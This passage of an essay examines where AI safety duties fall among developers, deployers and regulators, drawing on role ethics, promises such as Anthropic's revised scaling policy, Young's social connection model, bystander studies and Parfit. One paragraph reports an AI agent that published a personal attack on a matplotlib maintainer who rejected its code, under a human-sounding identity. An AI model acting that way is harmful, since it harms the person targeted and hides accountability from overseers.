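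The encyclopedia raises a difficulty for any view on which a role binds us simply because it is good. Suppose some neighbours start a reading group, declare everyone on the west side of town a member, and require members to attend. The group is harmless and probably does some good, but a resident who never joined is hardly obliged to attend. Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, thinks the standard view is widely held because it is true, and defends a more careful version of it against Hardimon.

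Declaring AI developers guardians of public safety raises the same difficulty. That might be an excellent role for them, but we would still need to show that they had accepted it.

One could reply that developers accepted the duty when they chose to build models. According to Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, roles have core obligations that nobody can deny without giving up the role. When King Lear refuses Cordelia a share of his kingdom, he says, "We have no such daughter", rather than saying that she is still his daughter but will get nothing. If safety is one of an AI developer's core obligations, a company can't build models and decline the duty.

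But Moreau also describes how widely cultures differ about what a role requires. Chinese families have traditionally expected grown children to obey their parents on all important matters, while many North Americans think grown children owe their parents far less. If people disagree this much about the duties of a son or daughter, they will surely disagree about the duties of an AI developer, a role that hardly existed a generation ago.

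### Where doctors' duties come from

Medicine is the best-known example of an occupation with special duties, so where those duties come from matters to anyone who wants to extend them to AI. MacDougall (2013), in *Physicians’ Strikes and the Competing Bases of Physicians’ Moral Obligations*, examines three possible sources. On practice-based accounts, the duties come from the nature of medical practice, such as from its aim of healing. On utilitarian accounts, doctors have special duties because people are better off when doctors have them. On social contract accounts, doctors owe something to society in return for what it gives them.

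MacDougall concludes that these accounts either fail or bind only those who have voluntarily accepted a profession's codes or traditions. He proposes voluntary commitment as a better foundation for doctors' special duties, rather than concluding that they have none.

Rhodes's own theory is a good test of this conclusion. She imagines an early society that lets one group learn anatomy, cut people open and give them substances that may be poisonous. Because these powers are dangerous, the society demands clear rules for using them, and the group has to accept the rules publicly. From this she derives a first duty to seek trust and deserve it, and a second to use medical powers for the good of patients and society. Why should a bargain in an imaginary society bind a nurse who qualified last year? The most convincing answer seems to be that she joined a profession whose duties she knew about,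 which is close to MacDougall's view.

Rhodes would not be satisfied with this answer, because she thinks a promise can't explain how an ordinary person's freedom to sit and read becomes a nurse's duty to get up. But promises often turn a freedom into a duty. I may spend Saturday at home unless I have promised to help a friend move.

None of the three accounts gives much support to a special duty for AI developers, even if it works for doctors. People build models for many purposes, so AI development has no single aim comparable to healing in medicine. On the utilitarian account, as on the competence view, the duty would move whenever someone else could do the job better. Society has not reserved model training for a licensed group, as it has reserved surgery for doctors, so developers have no comparable privilege for which they owe something in return. If developers have special duties like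 those of doctors, they probably acquired them by making commitments.

### Is AI development a profession?

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, Mittelstadt (2019) found at least 84 initiatives that had published ethical principles for AI. Many of these principles resembled those of medical ethics. He doubts that principles will work as well in AI as in medicine, because AI development lacks common aims and fiduciary duties, a professional history with settled norms, proven methods for putting principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability.

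For the undertaking view, the missing fiduciary duty matters most. A doctor undertakes to put her patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of a patient, and Mittelstadt points out that companies and their employees owe their main fiduciary duties to shareholders. In the gas case, the tenant needs a warning, but the property company wants fewer phone calls, the developer wants to keep its customer, and nobody at the developer has agreed to put the tenant first.

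However, people can take on a duty to strangers. Whitbeck, in *Responsibility and Creativity in Engineering*, describes codes of ethics that require engineers to put public health and safety ahead of other important values, such as a client's confidentiality. Most of the people this protects will never meet the engineer. Whitbeck uses this to explain why engineers, unlike doctors, have no general rule against leaving a project. A doctor may not abandon a patient without finding a replacement, because the relationship itself helps the patient to heal. So AI engineers may still have professional duties even though they have no one like a patient, but those duties would be more like a bridge designer's than a doctor's.

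Whitbeck also explains that such duties can be very demanding because someone responsible for safety has to achieve an end, and no list of actions will guarantee it. Engineers once asked mainly whether a device was safe in its intended use. They now also have to consider likely accidents, common misuse, careless maintenance and interactions with other technology. In one case, a hospital patient was connected to two devices plugged into opposite walls. A janitor plugged in a faulty vacuum cleaner in the next room, and the current in the ground wire killed the patient. An engineer who accepts responsibility for the safety of a tenants' assistant would likewise have to consider tenants who describe a gas leak as a smell of rotten eggs.

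If MacDougall is right about commitment, these codes bind engineers who have accepted them, for example by joining a professional society. Many AI developers come from other disciplines and have never joined one. Those who have joined risk little by ignoring the code, since Mittelstadt notes that the two largest computing societies, the IEEE and the ACM, can do no more than expel a member, who needs no licence to keep working. He also cites a study which found that the ACM's code had little effect on software engineers' everyday decisions, and a meta-analysis which found that codes affect behaviour only when organisations enforce them and make them part of their culture. These findings suggest that it would be unwise to rely on the codes, but they do not show that engineers who have accepted a code are free to ignore it, since a promise still binds when nobody enforces it.

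Some of this has changed since 2019. Several developers have replaced vague principles with detailed safety frameworks, which, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, have served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Accountability has therefore increased, but mostly for companies. Mittelstadt suggested licensing the developers of high-risk systems, and found it odd that we license professionals but not the people who build systems to replace them. In Britain, for example, an engineer who repairs a tenant's gas boiler has to be on a national register, while the people who train a model to advise the tenant about the boiler don't have to be on any register.

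### Roles inside the company

Even if AI development isn't a profession, a company can create roles with their own duties. Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, argues that a role often obliges the person who holds it to ignore some considerations that would otherwise matter. His example is Linda Keen, who headed Canada's nuclear safety regulator in 2007. Her inspectors found that a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators for its cooling pumps. Keen put the chance of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times what international standards allow. But the reactor made isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatments, and hospitals were running short. Ministers pressed her to let it reopen. She refused, because her job was to judge nuclear safety and Parliament's was to weigh safety against the shortage. Parliament overruled her,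 and the government later removed her from her post.

Russell thinks Keen was right, even if Parliament was also right to reopen the reactor. A safety officer at an AI company might be in a similar position if the directors ask her to approve a model because a rival is about to release one. If her role is to judge whether the model is safe, she should not take the rival into account. The directors can overrule her, but then they have to admit they are releasing a model their own officer considers unsafe.

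Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, makes a related argument about staff whose employers give them bad instructions. In her example, a financial adviser can pass her probation only by putting clients into high-risk investments that don't suit them, so her role seems to conflict with morality. Collins distinguishes the fundamental demands of a role from those an organisation imposes, and thinks the adviser should use the fundamental demands to challenge the imposed ones. By the same reasoning, if a manager tells a test engineer to skip the household emergencies, the engineer's own role gives her a reason to object, because she has accepted the job of finding faults. That reason doesn't depend on what her employer has promised the public.

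### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. GovAI explains that the first version defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. It also promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to update the policy regularly.

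Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) called the policy "the voluntary framework we use to mitigate catastrophic risks from AI systems" and said it wanted to keep what had worked, improve the rest and "increase the transparency and accountability of our decision-making". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive gave TIME a blunter explanation, that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

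The new policy replaces the old commitment with others. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, published risk reports, external review and an appendix on commitments related to competitors. The July 2026 edition is the ninth in less than three years.

In Whitbeck's terms, Anthropic could say that it is still pursuing the same end by different means. Someone who cares about safety might have good reason not to promise a pause if it would simply let less careful companies take the lead. But while outsiders can usually tell whether a company has stopped training a model, they find it much harder to tell whether its flexible response to a danger was adequate. The several promises Anthropic has made in place of the old one are therefore harder to check, though external review should help.

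Other developers have reserved the right to weaken their commitments. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, and would publicly acknowledge the adjustment. Some companies have abandoned other promises. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta among companies that once banned military uses of their models and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026.

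### Taking back a promise

Whether Anthropic did wrong depends partly on why promises bind us. Scanlon (1998), in *Promising*, describes two explanations. Many philosophers think promising is a social practice whose rules we should follow because the practice is useful or because it would be unfair not to. Others think that breaking a promise directly wrongs the person whose expectations we disappoint.

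Anthropic has a good defence if the rules of the practice are what matter, because promises can be conditional, like a promise to come to dinner if we finish work on time. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Effective Altruism Forum post giving its author's personal views, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy. In earlier versions, Anthropic warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers weren't making similar ones.

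The defence is weaker if people's expectations are what matter. The same post accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself to the mast, like Ulysses, so that it could not later change course. A company that knows people think its promise is firmer than it is, and benefits from their mistake, can't so easily rely on the promise's exact wording. How far this applies to Anthropic depends on what it did to correct the impression and on who relied on it.

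Several groups may have relied on such promises. An engineer might have turned down another job because she wanted to work for a company that would stop if it had to. A customer might have chosen Anthropic's model over a cheaper one. Legislators may have relied on them most of all, since Mittelstadt warned that companies' commitments to regulate themselves give policymakers a reason not to pass new laws. The tenant has probably never heard of the policy. Any duty the developer owes her because of its promises would be indirect, arising because her government or landlord took fewer precautions on her behalf.

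A published policy also isn't addressed to anyone in particular. Normally the person who received a promise can release the person who made it, but nobody can release a company from a promise to the whole world. Anthropic can surely still change its policy, so a better comparison may be a clinic that advertises its opening hours. The clinic can change them, but it should give people time to make other arrangements, and it shouldn't turn away patients who have already travelled there.

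How much notice is enough depends on how long people need to make other arrangements. Customers can switch to another model within weeks, but a legislature may need years to pass a law. Version 3.0 took effect on the day Anthropic announced it. The earlier warnings gave some notice, but legislators could learn from them only that the promise might disappear one day, which did little to help them decide when to start drafting a law.

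### The company that promises nothing

Suppose one developer promises to run ten safety tests on each model and runs eight, while another promises nothing and runs two. If duties came only from promises, the first developer would have failed in its duty and the second would have done nothing wrong, even though people would be safer with the first developer's model. Developers would also have a reason to promise less, since that would be the easiest way to avoid blame.

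This troubles people because the landlord, not the tenant, chose the developer, and the tenant faces the same danger from a bad answer about gas whether or not the company once published a policy. It also seems unfair to the companies that try, since critics couldn't accuse Anthropic of dropping a promise to pause if it had never made one.

A company may also argue that the task belongs to someone else. The Future of Life Institute ranked the French developer Mistral last for safety. Mistral replied, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that its models have open weights, so the businesses that use them decide how to deploy them and can build in the safety controls they need. It added that letting a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone is also a risk. This reply has some merit, but if developers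 were bound only by what they had undertaken, Mistral could decide for itself what it owes.

Defenders of the undertaking view can reply that promises add to our other duties without replacing them. The company that promises nothing still has to take due care with the dangers it creates, like anyone else, but it hasn't acquired the extra duties that the first company has. Breaking a promise doesn't make someone worse overall than a person who never made one. If I promise a charity £100 and give £80, I have let it down, but I have done more for it than my neighbour who gave nothing.

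This reply is sound, but accepting it means relying on the risk-creation view to justify much of what we want from a silent company. A more ambitious defender could argue that a company can undertake something without saying so. We expect a restaurant to serve safe food even if the menu doesn't promise it. Similarly, by selling an assistant for tenants' repairs, a developer might be accepting that the assistant should be fit to answer tenants.

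It is hard to show that selling a model counts as accepting a duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the philosopher A. John Simmons's conditions for consent through silence or conduct. In his view, people must know that the situation calls for consent, know how and when to give or refuse it, and be able to refuse without unreasonable hardship. Developers meet the last condition fairly well, because they can decline to sell to landlords. They may not meet the others, since nobody has settled what a company accepts when it sells a general-purpose model that customers will use in thousands of ways. The argument is strongest when the developer knows what the model is for. It would be stronger in every case if governments or industry bodies published clear standards and said that anyone who sells a model accepts them.

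### What a promise adds

Undertakings give the clearest support to the kind claim. A public laboratory with the same model, equipment and staff would not have to run the monthly tests that the developer promised the property company. The developer's duty therefore passes the strict test for being special, even if the model is perfectly safe and the laboratory could do the work more cheaply. But the duty comes from making the promise, not from being a developer, so a deployer that promises its tenants a staffed emergency line has the same sort of special duty.

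How far a promise supports the independence claim depends on its wording. If the developer promised to run the tests itself, it has to run them even if the regulator has run its own. If it promised only that somebody would run them, the regulator's tests may be enough. A deployer's negligence doesn't cancel either promise. But a company can make its promise conditional on what its rivals do, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done, and then its duty lasts only as long as the conditions are met.

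Developers' commitments give little support to the claim that developers in general should carry the larger part of the work. On this view, how much a developer owes depends on what it has promised, so it may owe more than anyone else in the chain or, if it has promised nothing, less than its own customers. To support the general claim, we would have to appeal to developers' skill or to the risks they create.

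## The view that safety is the task of the whole chain, and the worry that shared tasks get neglected

Supporters of the whole-chain view argue that safety is a task for everyone involved, and that being a developer doesn't in itself create a special duty. They start from cases where a developer has kept every promise it made about testing, but a tenant is still in danger because her landlord set the assistant to forward reports of gas leaks to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends.

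### What a model cannot know

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that we usually can't say whether a model is safe until we know how and where someone will use it. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email to trick people into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may be an ordinary message about an urgent deadline, with the malicious content only in an attachment that the model was never given. To make sure its model never wrote a phishing email, a developer would have to stop it from writing emails at all.

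Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern elsewhere. Most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist might ask are about synthetic biology in general. A model that refuses to write anything false can still summarise a true news story for someone who then presents it in a misleading way. They conclude that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use a model's output. Email providers, for instance, have been scanning messages for dangerous links for a couple of decades.

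This argument is mainly about misuse, and those who make it say it applies less strongly to other failures. They accept that it makes sense to study the model itself when the danger is that people will rely on its bad legal or medical advice. The gas case is much more like this than like phishing, because the tenant wasn't misusing the assistant, and telling someone to relight a flame near a gas leak is bad advice in any building. The developer could have found the fault without knowing anything about the property company.

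Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some precautions belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that deciding which belong where takes skill. The two sides are fairly close, since Narayanan and Kapoor do see some use in testing and training models. Their phishing example also depends on the model lacking context. A model working as an agent might write the email, build the fake login page and send out the link, which would give it most of that context.

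Narayanan and Kapoor don't excuse developers either. They think developers have a moral obligation to bear some of the costs of harmful uses, because they profit from the beneficial ones. They also warn that a developer has a reason not to look for kinds of misuse it couldn't prevent, since finding them would force it to admit that it was knowingly releasing a model criminals could use. They therefore want outsiders to lead this testing. If they are right, email providers and deployers have more to do than we might have thought, but developers don't necessarily have less to do.

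### Who decides what is safe enough

Singhal objects that developers' safety frameworks let each developer judge which risks are tolerable. Singhal supports this by distinguishing safety from security. Under an international standard, safety is freedom from intolerable risk, and what is tolerable depends on society's current values. Security in computing usually means enforcing a policy written by the system's owner. Singhal thinks the frameworks mostly offer security in this sense. Meta, for example, promises to proceed only if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", but Meta decides which levels are acceptable.

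Singhal compares this with gun ownership. A gun locked in a safe is secure because only its owner can use it, but people's safety from being shot depends on laws, training and the habits of gun owners.

This is a good reason to let a legislature decide which risks are acceptable, but as we saw when we discussed competence, developers could still have the main job of testing. Singhal accepts that safeguards in the model are necessary, and one of Singhal's own points suggests that developers matter more than other parties. A flaw in the training data, or in the instructions to the people who rank a model's answers, affects every copy of the model at once unless somebody downstream catches it. If the flaw leads to bad advice about gas, every landlord who uses the model inherits that advice, whereas the landlords' own mistakes will vary.

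Singhal would also ask more of developers in some respects than the law does now. Whenever someone reported a harm, a developer that kept its methods secret would have to show that its model was not the cause.

### The duties of states

According to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, the right to life gives states protective duties of their own. International human rights law doesn't directly bind companies, but it requires states to take reasonable steps against foreseeable threats to life, including threats from private businesses, even when the danger is uncertain or not yet imminent. The UN Human Rights Committee has considered threats from a rise in sea level 10 to 15 years away, and the European Court of Human Rights has applied the duty to a waste site and a reservoir close to people's homes. States must regulate the licensing, operation and supervision of dangerous activities, and make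 the people who run them take practical precautions.

The paper is mainly about human extinction, and whether AI threatens that is much less certain than whether a reservoir can flood a village. But if the argument is right, a government can't treat AI safety as a private matter for the industry.

However, this argument is awkward for the whole-chain view. A state's duty to license dangerous activities is special in the strict sense, because a private laboratory with equally good staff would have no such duty and no power to carry it out. Supporters who rely on this duty therefore accept that at least one party in the chain has a task because of the kind of party it is. States also protect people largely by making companies take precautions, so the state's duty is hardly a reason for companies to take none.

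### Young's social connection model

Perhaps the best-known theory of shared responsibility comes from the debate about sweatshops. In *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006), the political philosopher Iris Marion Young contrasts two models of responsibility. The liability model assigns responsibility only to the people whose actions caused a wrong. It works well for a factory owner who locks the fire exits, but less well for low wages throughout the clothing industry, which result from millions of people shopping, investing and competing for contracts, mostly within accepted rules.

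For problems like this, Young proposes a social connection model. Everyone who contributes to the process through their actions shares a responsibility to change it, even if they have done nothing blameworthy. The responsibility is forward-looking, and people can meet it only by acting together. It can also be greater for some than for others, or call for different actions, and Young suggests four things to consider:

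- Power: some people have more influence over the process. A large clothing brand can change the terms on which it buys, and a single shopper can't.
- Privilege: some people benefit from the process, such as shoppers who get cheap clothes.
- Interest: some people would gain from changing it. For Young this includes the victims, so garment workers share the responsibility too.
- Collective ability: some people already belong to groups that can act together, such as unions, churches and student societies.

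A summary of research on AI engineers published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute compares AI supply chains with Nike's, which at first denied responsibility for conditions in the factories that made its shoes because a subcontractor ran them. On Young's account, Nike was still responsible, because it had the power to demand better conditions and benefited from the bad ones. The same reasoning applies to a developer that leaves safety to its customers. A tenants' association would also have some responsibility, since its members have a strong interest in safe advice about gas and can put pressure on landlords together.

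Young's social connection model fits the share claim well, because it describes a common responsibility that some people bear more of than others. She did not mean it to replace the liability model, though. A developer that skipped a cheap test and sold its AI system anyway is more like the factory owner who locked the fire exits than a shopper who bought a T-shirt. Young's model is better suited to problems that no company could solve alone, such as the competition that pushes all of them to release AI systems early.

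Critics worry that the model lets people off too lightly. *Iris Young, Radical Responsibility, and War* objects that it plays down Americans' culpability for voting to continue the Iraq war when they re-elected George W. Bush. Martha Nussbaum objected more generally, in her foreword to Young's book *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), that if someone has a responsibility to act and doesn't, we should eventually blame them for it. Otherwise a developer could acknowledge its share of the responsibility year after year and never act on it.

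### The problem of many hands

So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980, and Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) lists it as one of the four barriers to accountability she identified, along with blaming harm on bugs, blaming the computer, and owning software without accepting liability for it.

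People use Thompson's phrase for two problems. One is that we can't find anyone to blame after something goes wrong, as in Neiman's example of the insurance company. The other is that nobody does a necessary job because everyone expects someone else to do it. Either problem can occur without the other. If the property company clearly agrees in a contract to test the assistant, then forgets, we know whom to blame, but the tenant is no safer.

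*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* gives three reasons why a business at the end of a supply chain may not know about a risk it is supposed to manage. Its suppliers may keep what they know confidential, a supplier may not realise it has created a risk, or the risk may come from the way two suppliers' products interact. The last is especially hard to deal with because it can arise even when each company does its own work properly. Suppose the developer's model correctly tells tenants to leave the building and call the emergency line, but only after two sentences of sympathy. If the property company's program cuts every reply to two sentences to fit in a text message, tenants will see only the sympathy. Neither company would find the fault by testing its own product.

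Nguyen and colleagues describe a real case in which the number of people involved made it difficult to find a culprit. An AI agent running on OpenClaw, an open-source agent system, submitted a change to matplotlib, a popular Python programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent's accounts used a human-sounding identity, and nobody could identify the person operating it for over a week. OpenClaw's programmers, the company that supplied the model and the people who wrote plug-ins had all contributed something, and OpenClaw's licence disclaims liability.

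Nguyen and colleagues argue that in some arrangements no one can be made accountable, however hard people try, unless the arrangement changes. They may be right, but some of the changes would be small. If websites required every agent's account to name the person running it, the volunteer would at least have known whom to complain to.

### What engineers say

Interviews with engineers suggest how companies can neglect a task they share. Widder and Nafus (2022), in *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, interviewed 27 people who worked on AI in companies, universities and open-source projects on four continents. The participants consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but they almost always thought someone outside their own team should deal with it.

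Their reasons depended on where they worked in the chain. One engineer far from the final product compared himself to someone who makes machines for making pipes. If a customer used the pipes as gun barrels, he didn't see how he could prevent it, because "I didn't make the gun". Another, who put together translation demos from existing parts, didn't take full responsibility for the software he had built on, and thought final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Even a technical lead close to the end of the chain, whose company sold finished virtual-reality products to the defence industry, seemed to place responsibility elsewhere and was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

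Widder and Nafus trace much of this neglect to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts so that people can work on one without understanding the rest. Modularity is good engineering, but it can lead people to treat the consequences of their work as another team's responsibility.

There were exceptions. Members of a team building a body scanner tried it on themselves and talked about how it made them feel. An engineer on another project watched videos of garment workers on shifts from six in the morning until nine at night, and realised that her team's software would report them for resting. Her team kept putting the project off until the client gave up. So engineers can take responsibility for distant harms, particularly when they have seen the people affected.

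These interviews took place before ChatGPT, so as a description of the industry they are now mostly of historical interest. An earlier study, *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems* (2019), had similarly found that developers passed the main responsibility to users, no matter how responsibly the developers themselves behaved. The topic was still common in the more recent study by Nguyen and colleagues, which drew on interviews with 27 engineers, lawyers and researchers. They assigned 24 passages to the theme of responsibility spread across several organisations, and 23 to responsibility spread within one. They warn that these counts show how much material supports each theme, not how common the problem is.

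Griffin, Green and Welie (2025), in *Excuses, excuses*, also write about individual engineers and data scientists rather than companies. They relied only on existing studies in which such people discussed their moral agency, and compared what they said with the excuses that Thompson and Nissenbaum associate with the problem of many hands. They conclude that it is morally unjustifiable for the industry to let its engineers be so unthinking about their responsibilities. But they also find evidence that engineers see themselves as responsible for more than their job descriptions. They think engineers lack a community that would examine their choices, and often a workplace where they could act on their conscience.

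The paper draws on the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's account of a railway official called J. J's superiors had taught him to care about running trains on time and not about what they carried. In wartime, the trains carried munitions and then Jews on their way to extermination camps. J said afterwards that he hadn't known, and that it wasn't for someone in his position to know. MacIntyre still thought him responsible, because J had helped to make himself into a person who didn't ask.

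An engineer who says that ethics isn't part of her job may be describing the job accurately. If so, her employer chose to leave ethics out of the job, and that choice didn't remove any duties the employer already had. If every company in the chain said that ethics wasn't its job, they might all be wrong.

### How experts divide responsibility

The AI risk experts whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed gave the highest responsibility ratings to general-purpose developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. People affected by AI, whether or not they use it, received a median of only 2 or 3 out of 5 for most risks, although the experts considered them among the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that they lack "both the agency and systemic leverage to mitigate risk". The study is less clear about users. Their responsibility is moderate at most in the results, but the discussion section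 groups them with deployers and infrastructure providers as having moderate to high responsibility for many risks.

The experts came from 37 countries, but 79 per cent were from Europe or North America. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may also be unusually worried about it. The experts rated only risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Between rounds, they read one another's ratings and reasons and could revise their own ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. Saeri and colleagues counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90 per cent of answers were within a point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. By this strict test, the experts agreed about general-purpose developers for most of the risks.

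It is harder to tell what the experts agreed on, because each gave a single score covering obligation, capability and causal influence. One expert might rate developers 3 for obligation and 5 for each of the other two, while another might rate them 5 for obligation and 4 for each of the others. Both sets of ratings average 4.3, so both experts might answer 4 despite disagreeing about what developers owe. Since capability is part of the definition, we also can't use the scores as independent evidence for the competence view. Saeri and colleagues say that disagreement about responsibility is largely normative, so more data won't resolve it.

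The ratings still count against the simplest version of the whole-chain view, that everybody has much the same responsibility. But they also show why people worry about sharing responsibility, since if developers and governments are both highly responsible, each can wait for the other to act. Saeri and colleagues warn of an "accountability sink", in which a responsibility that many share ends up belonging to nobody. Competition makes this more likely, because a developer that slows down to take precautions bears the disadvantage alone while everyone benefits, and it may then press governments for weaker rules. Yet sharing can also make people safer, since one party's safeguards may catch what another's miss.

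### What bystanders do

The psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané tested what happens to a shared task in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968). They put students in separate rooms and asked them to talk over an intercom about the problems of college life. Each student believed the group had two, three or six members, but the other voices were recordings. One of the recorded speakers then seemed to have a seizure and begged for help. The experimenters timed how long the student took to leave the room and tell someone.

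Eighty-five per cent of the students who thought they were the only one listening went for help before the seizure ended, compared with 62 per cent of those who thought one other person could hear and 31 per cent of those who thought four others could. Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so they didn't seem indifferent. Darley and Latané's explanation, which they called diffusion of responsibility, was that students felt less obliged to act when they thought others could.

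If all five listeners in this experiment had been real and had acted independently, each with a 31 per cent chance of going for help, the chance that none of them went would have been 0.69 to the fifth power, or 16 per cent. The victim would therefore have had an 84 per cent chance of getting help, so the experiment doesn't support the common reading that a task shared by many is done by none.

| People who could hear the victim | Chance that each went for help before the seizure ended | Chance that at least one would |
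|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 85% |
| 2 | 62% | 86% |
| 5 | 31% | 84% |

Each person did less in a larger group, by about enough to cancel out the advantage of having more people. The victim would still have had reason to prefer a single listener, because the average time before help came rose from 52 seconds to 166 as the groups got larger. Only 13 students were in the largest groups, so we shouldn't make too much of how closely the figures in the last column match.

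Later research has made the effect look less general. In 2011 Peter Fischer and colleagues combined the results of about fifty years of studies, with more than 7,700 participants. They confirmed that people were less likely to help when others were present, but the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. Richard Philpot and colleagues (2020) watched security-camera recordings of 219 real conflicts in public places in Britain, the Netherlands and South Africa. At least one bystander intervened in about nine out of ten conflicts, and this was more likely when more people were present.

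Training and agreement also affect whether bystanders help. In 1988, Cramer and colleagues staged an accident in which a workman fell off a ladder. Ordinary students were less likely to help when a passive companion was present, but registered nurses were not. In Thomas Moriarty's 1975 experiment, people on a New York beach watched a stranger steal a radio from a neighbour's blanket. When the neighbour had asked them to keep an eye on his things, 95 per cent tried to stop the thief. When he had only asked them for a light or the time, 20 per cent did.

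We should be careful about applying any of this to companies. The students had seconds to decide and couldn't speak to one another, while a developer and a deployer have months and can write a contract. A company also saves money by leaving testing to others, and the students had no such incentive to stay in their rooms.

The experiments also don't establish who has a duty. Someone who hears a seizure and could easily fetch help ought to do so, even if most people in her position don't. Darley and Latané explained why the students hesitated without saying that they were right to. Similarly, Widder and Nafus can show that engineers pass responsibility along the chain, but we need an ethical argument to decide where it should stop. We can still use this research to recognize arrangements that will probably fail. If we know that people neglect unassigned tasks, leaving an important one unassigned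 is itself a kind of carelessness.

### Naming who does what

The people on the beach behaved so differently because only one of them had been given a task, although the others could also have acted. A sensible supporter of the whole-chain view will therefore want to go beyond saying that everyone is responsible, and can ask for a list that assigns each precaution to someone. For example, the developer would test the model's answers about gas, the property company would check how its own software changes those answers, and the regulator would make sure that both had done so. Statutes already give deployers some tasks like these.

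Naming someone as responsible for a task isn't enough, because they may lack the power to do it. Nguyen and colleagues call this nominal responsibility. A safety officer who can't delay a release, for example, has only nominal responsibility for it. Conflicting tasks can also cause trouble. According to *What's my role?* (2024), Thompson recommends giving them to different bodies and creating further bodies for oversight. A company's sales director, for example, would not also decide whether its model had passed its safety tests. But the overseers would add to the number of people sharing responsibility, and someone would have to make clear which failures they were supposed to catch.

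Once everyone has a task, the whole-chain view looks similar to the kind claim, since the developer and the property company each have duties the other lacks. The remaining disagreement is about where these duties come from. On the whole-chain view, they come from how we have divided the work, and we could divide it differently. On the risk-creation and undertaking views, developers can have duties of their own before anyone has divided the work.

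This matters most for tasks that nobody thought to list. Suppose the list covers gas leaks but not carbon monoxide, a poisonous gas with no smell, and a tenant tells the assistant that everyone in her flat has a headache. A supporter of the whole-chain view can rightly say that all the parties should have noticed the gap and should now agree on who will fill it, but this leaves each of them in much the same position as a student listening to the seizure. Under the risk-creation view, the companies that put the assistant in front of tenants must find out whether it is dangerous or stop it from answering, even while the list is incomplete. Supporters of the whole-chain view could adopt this as a rule for unassigned tasks, but they would then be treating those who create a risk differently from everyone else in the chain.

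## Whether a developer's duty shrinks when regulators and deployers share the same harm

When the developer, the property company and the regulator could each prevent the same explosion, the duty to prevent it doesn't divide into thirds. The developer may have less to do once others have taken effective precautions, but not just because they ought to take them.

Derek Parfit criticised this sort of arithmetic in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, flood water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft, and four people can save them all by standing on a platform that raises a lift. On what Parfit called the share-of-the-total view, each rescuer saves a quarter of the miners, or 25 people. Suppose one of the four, Ann, could instead save ten other people by herself, and a fifth person is ready to take her place. On this view, Ann should stay, because 25 is more than ten. But if she goes,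 110 people will live instead of 100.

In another version, nobody can take Ann's place, so all the miners will die if she leaves, but she could save 50 people elsewhere. On the share-of-the-total view she should go, because 50 is more than her share of 25, but then only 50 people would live instead of 100.

Parfit thought Ann should ask how many people would live if she stayed and how many if she left. Once she knows that, she has no reason to divide the number of miners by four.

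A developer can't treat a test on household emergencies as only one-third its responsibility because the deployer and the regulator are also responsible for preventing the harm. But it can consider how much harm the test would prevent beyond what they already prevent, and sometimes that will be very little.

### Three safeguards at once

Suppose that tenants send the assistant 10,000 messages a year where a bad answer could get someone hurt. The developer's training stops 90 per cent of these dangerous cases, the property company's filter stops 90 per cent of those that reach it, and the regulator's inspections stop 50 per cent of the rest. If the safeguards are independent, meaning that each catches the same proportion whatever the others have caught, multiplying the proportions they miss gives 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.005, so half a per cent of the dangerous cases, or 50 a year, get through.

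| Safeguards in place | Dangerous cases that get through |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Developer only | 10% |
| Deployer and regulator | 5% |
| All three | 0.5% |

On its own, the developer's safeguard cuts harm from 100 per cent to 10, a reduction of 90 percentage points. When the regulator's and deployer's safeguards are also in place, it cuts harm from 5 per cent to 0.5, a reduction of only 4.5 points, because the other two would have caught most of the same cases. Yet in both situations, dropping the developer's safeguard makes the harm ten times as large.

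Tenants care about how many of them get hurt. A developer that wants to save money will prefer to cite the 4.5 points and its critics the factor of ten, but neither figure shows how many more dangerous cases get through. Here, dropping the safeguard lets through another 450 a year. If there were only ten dangerous cases a year, it would let through about one more every two years. So other people's precautions weaken the developer's reason for having its own, but that reason may still be very strong when a model has millions of users.

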